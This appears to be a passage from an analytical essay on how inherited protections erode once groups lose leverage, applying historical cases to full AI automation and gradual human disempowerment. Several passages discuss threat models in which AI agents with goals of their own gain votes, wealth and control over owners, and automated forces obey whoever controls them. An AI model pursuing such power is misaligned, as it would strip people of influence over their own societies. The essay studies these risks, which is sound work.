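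Politicians openly repealed protections for people whose votes they did not fear, such as cloth workers and mothers on welfare. They used quieter methods when the law was hard to change or many people benefited from it. They can also revise these quieter methods to target people more precisely. Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century* describes how Louisiana revised rules that had excluded too many white voters.

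Repeal often came after protections had already weakened. Employers had ignored parts of the old cloth laws for generations before Parliament suspended them, and cash welfare had lost much of its value by 1996. Measuring the lag to the date of repeal can therefore greatly overstate how long people were protected.

Kuwait's emir closed parliament openly but presented the closure as temporary. His 2024 order has almost the same wording as the 1976 order, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

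### What triggered the end

Losing leverage makes a protection easier to break, but somebody still needs a reason to break it. In the Highlands the reason was the profit from sheep farming. Devine thinks growing markets did much more than political change to start the clearances. The number of sheep in Sutherland rose from about 15,000 in 1811 to 130,000 in 1820. Profit also drove the change in the cloth trade. The House of Commons committee of 1806 began its report by noting with satisfaction that the industry's problems did not come from any decline in its prosperity.

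A shortage of money was the main trigger for the miners' cuts of the early 1960s, the Social Security cuts of 1983 and Detroit's pension cuts, which are not in the table. A change of government came before the repeal of the federal election laws in 1894, the American tax cuts of the 1980s and the latest closure in Kuwait. But governments change often, and most changes of government leave protections in place. Thatcher's government cut the top tax rate soon after taking office, yet social spending hardly fell as a share of national income.

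More surprisingly, people also lost protections because they tried to use them. Parliament suspended the cloth laws about a year after workers began seriously trying to enforce them. In 1938 Kuwait's ruler dissolved the merchants' assembly after it asked for his oil income. The emir closed the National Assembly in 2024, five weeks after opposition candidates had again done well in an election, according to The Soufan Center, a security research group. Tasnim's *Kuwaiti Emir Dissolves National Assembly* (2024) reports that he accused some members of obstructing ministerial appointments and challenging his right to choose the prime minister. A protection that has survived for decades may therefore be less secure than it looks if nobody has used it against powerful people.

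This also means protections do not decay at a fixed rate. The lag depends partly on how long it takes someone powerful to find a good enough reason to act. In another case, something as profitable as sheep farming might appear much sooner or much later.

### Why the lags are an uncertain guide

These cases are well known because people fought over them and historians recorded the results, so they are not a random sample. Protections that vanished without a struggle, or survived without anyone noticing, are harder to find, and we do not know which of the two is more common. Five of the nine rows are American and two are British, so many of the cases share laws, parties and economic history. With so few cases and six explanations, several combinations of causes would fit equally well.

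The most serious problem is that nearly every group kept some leverage. Highland tenants could still supply recruits, Black southerners still picked the cotton, and retired miners could vote. The lags therefore combine the time a protection lasted through habit or respect for the law with the time it lasted because breaking it would still have hurt those in power.

In the Highlands, for example, landlords had their own reasons to keep tenants for most of the 61 years. At first they had no better use for the land, and later they wanted recruits. There was almost no time when custom alone clearly protected the tenants.

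High taxes on the rich may be the best measure of how long habit sustains a policy, because governments kept them for decades after they stopped needing mass armies. Scheve and Stasavage's estimates imply that half of a wartime increase disappeared in about 10 to 15 years. But these taxes also had some support besides habit, since most voters did not pay the top rate and could vote for politicians who wanted to keep it.

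If a group lost all its leverage and had no outside protector, we should expect shorter lags than those in the table. We cannot calculate how much shorter, because none of the nine protections clearly survived on habit alone.

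## What full automation would change

People in democracies still have most of the leverage that full automation would take away, because employers need their work and governments depend on taxing it. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 per cent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of Britain's.

### Leverage in late 2026

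American workers' share of national income is the lowest in nearly a century. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, if that continues, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

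A separate government measure, which covers only businesses and includes an estimate for the self-employed, was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter. Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that this was the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000. AI can explain only part of the decline. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

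Workers can also lose income without losing leverage. Dockers who earn only a small part of a port's revenue can still close it by striking. Full automation could instead remove workers' leverage while leaving them some income. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and finds that labour's share of income tends towards zero while wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person. A strike in that economy would achieve nothing, because employers could replace the strikers for about the same money.

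Employment figures do not yet show full automation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

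Some workers have used their leverage to limit automation. American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 to demand a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They did not get one, but Dorrell reports that they won protection against fully automated equipment. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI in scriptwriting. Union contracts last a few years, so these workers will keep their gains only if they can still threaten a strike when the contracts expire.

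Voters have also used formal power. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, by CNBC's count. Opponents mostly objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. These votes matter because AI companies still need land and permits, though they can often build elsewhere. State legislatures might also overrule local restrictions, much as Parliament suspended the cloth laws once workers began to enforce them.

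### Elections that decide less

In the pessimistic case, citizens could lose influence over their government even if elections continue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that citizens influence a government both by voting and by doing work it cannot do without. They think the influence that comes from work may matter more, and that we underestimate it because no government has ever managed without its people.

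A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy and content. If it then paid them all an income, they would depend on it far more than it depended on them. Such dependence can leave people exposed, as it did Kuwaitis who lost their citizenship.

Governments also depend on people to use force for them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a ruler who harms the communities they come from risks losing their loyalty. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Automated forces would remove this check if they obeyed whoever controlled them. AI surveillance might also help police stop protests before they began.

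Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate much of the work of the officials who draft laws, judge cases and decide claims, because machines will be cheaper and faster. Elected politicians might still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones meant. Citizens might need AI help even to understand the rules they lived under.

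After full automation, people would keep voting for decades while their votes decided less and less. This would resemble Acemoglu and Robinson's captured democracy, except that no elite would have to plan it. Public services might even improve, and crime might fall.

*Gradual Disempowerment* offers little direct evidence for its argument. Its claim about taxes relies on evidence from rentier states, but oil has done much less measurable damage to existing democracies than to dictatorships' chances of becoming democratic. Its claim about soldiers and police is better supported, because regimes have often fallen when their own forces would not defend them.

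### Habit, competition and inequality

Even pessimists accept that laws and customs are slow to change, but they doubt that this can protect citizens forever when countries compete with each other. When governments needed educated workers and large armies, treating people well helped a country compete. If machines did the work and the fighting, a country that spent heavily on its citizens might fall behind one that spent the money on more machines.

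How far it fell behind would depend on how much its citizens received. Suppose two countries could each grow by 30 per cent a year if they reinvested all their income. One pays its citizens 0.7 per cent of its income, enough to fund every pension in the earlier example of an economy that had grown tenfold, while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the first country's economy would be only about 8 per cent smaller than its rival's. If it paid its citizens 30 per cent, its economy would be half the size of its rival's after ten years. Competition is therefore a much greater threat to an equal share of the wealth than to a decent minimum income.

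Democracies might also lose some of the advantages that helped them spread. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and finds that they have tended to grow faster, win more wars and handle information better than dictatorships. The advantage in handling information may be the most fragile, because AI might help a dictatorship process enough information to run an economy well, which Soviet planners could not do.

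Von Knebel's review supports only part of the pessimistic case. He finds little connection between how many citizens own guns and how democratic their country is, and doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy's rise. He considers rising inequality and automated armies the most plausible causes of democratic decline, but does not estimate when it might happen.

*AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024), a summary of an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that great inequality weakens democracy by giving the rich more political influence and making everyone else angrier. A weaker democracy then does less to reduce inequality. Bell and Korinek think a shock such as the sudden loss of many jobs could accelerate this cycle, though they believe governments can still prevent it. If a shock could accelerate the cycle, several quiet decades would be poor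 evidence that a protection was safe.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which elites no longer need workers or soldiers. They would then have a reason to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income. Carvalho sees the closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

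That comparison fits citizens of a democracy only loosely, since colonised peoples could not vote out their colonisers. Treaties were the closest thing colonised peoples had to an inherited protection. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations, many while it still wanted these nations as allies or feared them as enemies, and later broke many of the treaties. A few have regained some force. In 2020, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the reservation it promised to the Creek Nation in the nineteenth century.

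Carvalho also mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who quickly lost their privileges. The government began conscripting commoners in 1873. Three years later it forced the samurai to exchange their hereditary stipends for bonds, and in 1877 its new army crushed a samurai revolt. A majority with the vote would be harder to dispossess than the samurai, who were a small minority and whose stipends had taken a large part of the budget.

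### Why democracy might adapt

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democratic government to survive full automation. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrialisation was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth but did not foresee that democracies would respond by building welfare states. The obvious objection is that employers and governments needed workers throughout that period, so we cannot infer from it how democracies would treat people nobody needed.

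Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is a challenge for Goldstein and Salib because it explains democracy as the elite's response to the threat of revolt. Goldstein and Salib are not sure that the threat would disappear. AI may help governments detect rebels, but technology may also give ordinary people more destructive weapons, and leaders would then have more to fear from citizens than they do now. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, likewise argues that people can have power because they can destroy things, even if nobody needs them to produce anything.

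Threatening to release a virus would be a poor replacement for the strike. Strikes need large numbers to succeed, and workers can reach a settlement and return the next day. A handful of people could threaten to release a virus, and the majority would be among the victims if they carried it out. The danger would also give governments a good reason to watch everyone more closely. Trammell accepts that society would have to find a safer way to share power, and compares this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit, but does not say what the political equivalent of the gym would be.

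Goldstein and Salib also consider governments that use AI to make revolt impossible. They suggest that the AI agents might have goals of their own, and that agents who owned little might want high taxes and generous transfers too. That might preserve redistribution, but the AI agents would hold the leverage. Goldstein and Salib warn that AI voters could quickly outnumber human ones unless the law limited their votes or their numbers.

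A better argument for a long lag is that full automation would leave most voters needing support, so a politician who wanted to win an election would have to offer it. Mothers on cash welfare, by contrast, were a minority whom many voters resented. Goldstein and Salib draw this argument from selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behaviour by how many supporters they need to stay in power. A dictator can buy the loyalty of a few generals, but a democratic leader needs millions of supporters, and the cheapest way to please them is with public goods that everybody can use.

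If one private company owned all the AI, the majority could vote to regulate it heavily or take it over. Goldstein and Salib call this arrangement stable as long as a small minority of voters produces most of the wealth. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's condition for a coup, however, it may be unstable, because an owner who expected to lose almost everything would tolerate a very destructive coup to prevent the loss. The voters would also need someone to carry out their decision, and the company's machines might be running the police and the tax office.

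Goldstein and Salib argue that the comparison with rentier states is also weaker than it looks. A government that taxed AI companies would depend on production at home rather than rent from abroad, and the owners could refuse to pay or could shut down their machines. This is a fair correction, but it shows only that the owners would have leverage. Ordinary citizens would share in that leverage if ownership were widespread, and Goldstein and Salib agree that politics could be very different if a few companies owned the best systems.

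They also doubt that human work would become worthless. Even if AI did every task better, people might specialise in the tasks where its advantage was smallest, and some customers would still prefer a human. Kulveit answers the point about specialisation in a later essay, *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*. Specialisation helps the weaker worker because the stronger one cannot do two jobs at once, but an AI system can if somebody pays to run another copy. The price of human work could therefore fall to less than a thousandth of today's minimum wage.

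### Would owners protect everyone's property?

Protection might also last because the powerful need the law too. Owners of AI companies would want courts to enforce their contracts with one another. AI systems that did business independently might also rely on courts for this, and paying taxes might cost them less than operating outside the law. If the same courts protected a billionaire's data centre and a pensioner's shares, the billionaire would have a reason to preserve those courts.

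Courts can protect some people and exclude others. Courts in the American South continued to enforce landowners' contracts after Black citizens had lost the vote. Kulveit points out in an essay that a property right is often just an entry in a database that a government or company controls, and that it has value only while the state is willing to enforce it. Economists who assume that property will be safe are therefore also assuming that the government will be stable.

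Pensioners keep their rights and an income without working, but this doesn't prove that other citizens could do the same after full automation. Pensioners vote in large numbers, most of them used to work, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves. The owners of an automated economy would have no similar reason to expect to need a basic income one day.

Even secure property might not preserve people's power. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren Millidge, 2024) compares people living off their ownership of AI companies to Europe's landed aristocracy. Aristocrats owned most of the wealth and controlled politics when industrialisation began, but they lost their dominance over the next one or two centuries, often peacefully. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and much of the profit went to the people who built them.

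Millidge expects something similar if AI systems can own property. If 1 per cent of human owners' share of the economy passed to AI systems in each round of investment and never returned, that share would halve after 69 rounds. Rapid growth would make the rounds shorter. Human owners would also struggle to control companies whose AI managers understood the business much better than they did. People might still become richer in absolute terms.

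Yet Millidge thinks human political power will outlast human economic power, in a transition of many decades or even centuries. Britain's aristocracy is a partly encouraging example. Most hereditary peers kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999, more than a century after farm rents began to fall in the late 1870s. However, the House lost its veto over most laws in 1911 and could then only delay them.

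In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet is still subject to human control and today's property law. He would expect ideas about property to change considerably. Thompson is an optimist who believes people will keep paying for human company and human art, so he does not see this change as a threat. But while voters might decide that nobody should own the machines that feed everyone, the owners might instead decide that everyone else's claims no longer count.

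### What would make a delay useful

A long delay helps only if people notice that their protections are weakening while they can still do something about it. Rising incomes could hide the problem. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for some time as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. A worker might therefore get an unusually large pay rise a few years before losing all bargaining power.

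Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. These figures might give earlier warning than wages would, but they are weak evidence about rights. To detect a hollow lag, people would also need to see whether governments still give up power after losing elections, as Hungary's did in April 2026, and whether officials still obey court rulings they dislike.

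Citizens may find it harder to act in time than to notice that they are losing leverage. They would do best to bargain before machines replace them, as the miners' union did, but workers will probably not all lose their leverage at the same time. If the youngest and most exposed workers lose their jobs first, they will be a minority asking for help from people who still have jobs, as the unemployed miners were in the early 1960s. Once most people are out of work, they will have a majority of the votes but will no longer be able to strike.

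Fast growth would leave less time to respond. Some economists think AI could raise growth to between 20 and 30 per cent a year. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double, while one growing at 30 per cent takes less than three. Elections and court cases might not speed up to match. A lag of many years could include more economic change than the whole twentieth century, so the lags in past cases may be a poor guide to how much time people would have.

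Citizens could use the time to vote for something that does not depend on their work, such as ownership of capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth after debts, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022, according to Trammell. Property, usually their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half, and an ordinary house does not help an automated economy grow. A government could give people shares or build up a public fund, as Norway did.

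Leicht's objection still applies, since whoever can ignore citizens can also take their shares away. Owners can also lose money in less obvious ways. Inflation soon reduced the value of the bonds that the samurai had received in place of their stipends. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, whether or not they work. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

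Ownership might still be worth having. A dividend that reaches every household gives millions of people the same reason to resist a cut, as Social Security does. Trammell argues that governments should spread capital itself and not only its income, because the state could otherwise own everything and pay people an allowance. Small shareholders would gain limited control because of the problem with managers that Millidge describes, so shares would protect people best if organisations could vote and sue on their behalf.

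Congress could also change benefits, by no longer relying on the payroll tax to fund pensions and by removing the work tests from other programmes. Bell and Korinek advise governments not to require work in return for help if AI destroys many jobs. The United States is moving in the opposite direction with its new work requirement for Medicaid.

Trammell thinks redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage them to work, and inherited wealth seems less deserved than wages. But owners can avoid taxes on capital by moving their investments abroad. If one country raises its tax and investors put all their new money in another, the second country will have twice as much capital as the first in almost a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in less than a year at a 100 per cent return. Land cannot move, but land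 and other natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

Mobile capital might make democracy safer, even though it makes benefits harder to fund. The research that von Knebel reviews suggests that elites accept democracy more easily when they can move their wealth to where voters can't tax it. If data centres turn out to be as hard to move as oil wells, voters could tax them more heavily, but the owners would have a stronger reason to take away the vote. An agreement between countries to tax capital at similar rates would make benefits easier to fund, but it might also strengthen that motive.

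### Why lost protections might not return

Most groups that recovered a protection had gained new leverage or found a powerful ally. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst governments of the past relied on people. This reliance gave their subjects some influence and helped bring down regimes that could not meet basic needs. A fully automated state could remain rich and well defended however badly it treated its citizens.

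Migration would also be less useful. Black southerners gained leverage by moving to northern cities such as Chicago and Detroit, where their work was needed, but under full automation there might be nowhere that needed migrants' work. Foreign governments could still put pressure on a country that mistreated its people, as the European Union did with Hungary. They would be less likely to if they had automated at the same time and their own citizens had lost influence too. A country that automated more slowly might care more, but it would probably be weaker.

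Designers could build automated police and military systems that refuse unlawful orders. This would preserve some of the protection that human soldiers provide, as long as the government could not retrain the systems or change the law they followed. Citizens would have to demand this safeguard before the systems were in place, because afterwards they would have little means of getting it.

Divisions among the powerful might be the best remaining chance of restoring citizens' protections. A politician or owner who was losing to rivals might offer the public more rights in return for support, and Kuwait's emir may have had a similar motive in 1962. Public support would be valuable if elections still decided who governed, but if they had become a formality, someone losing a power struggle would do better to seek help from whoever controlled the machines.
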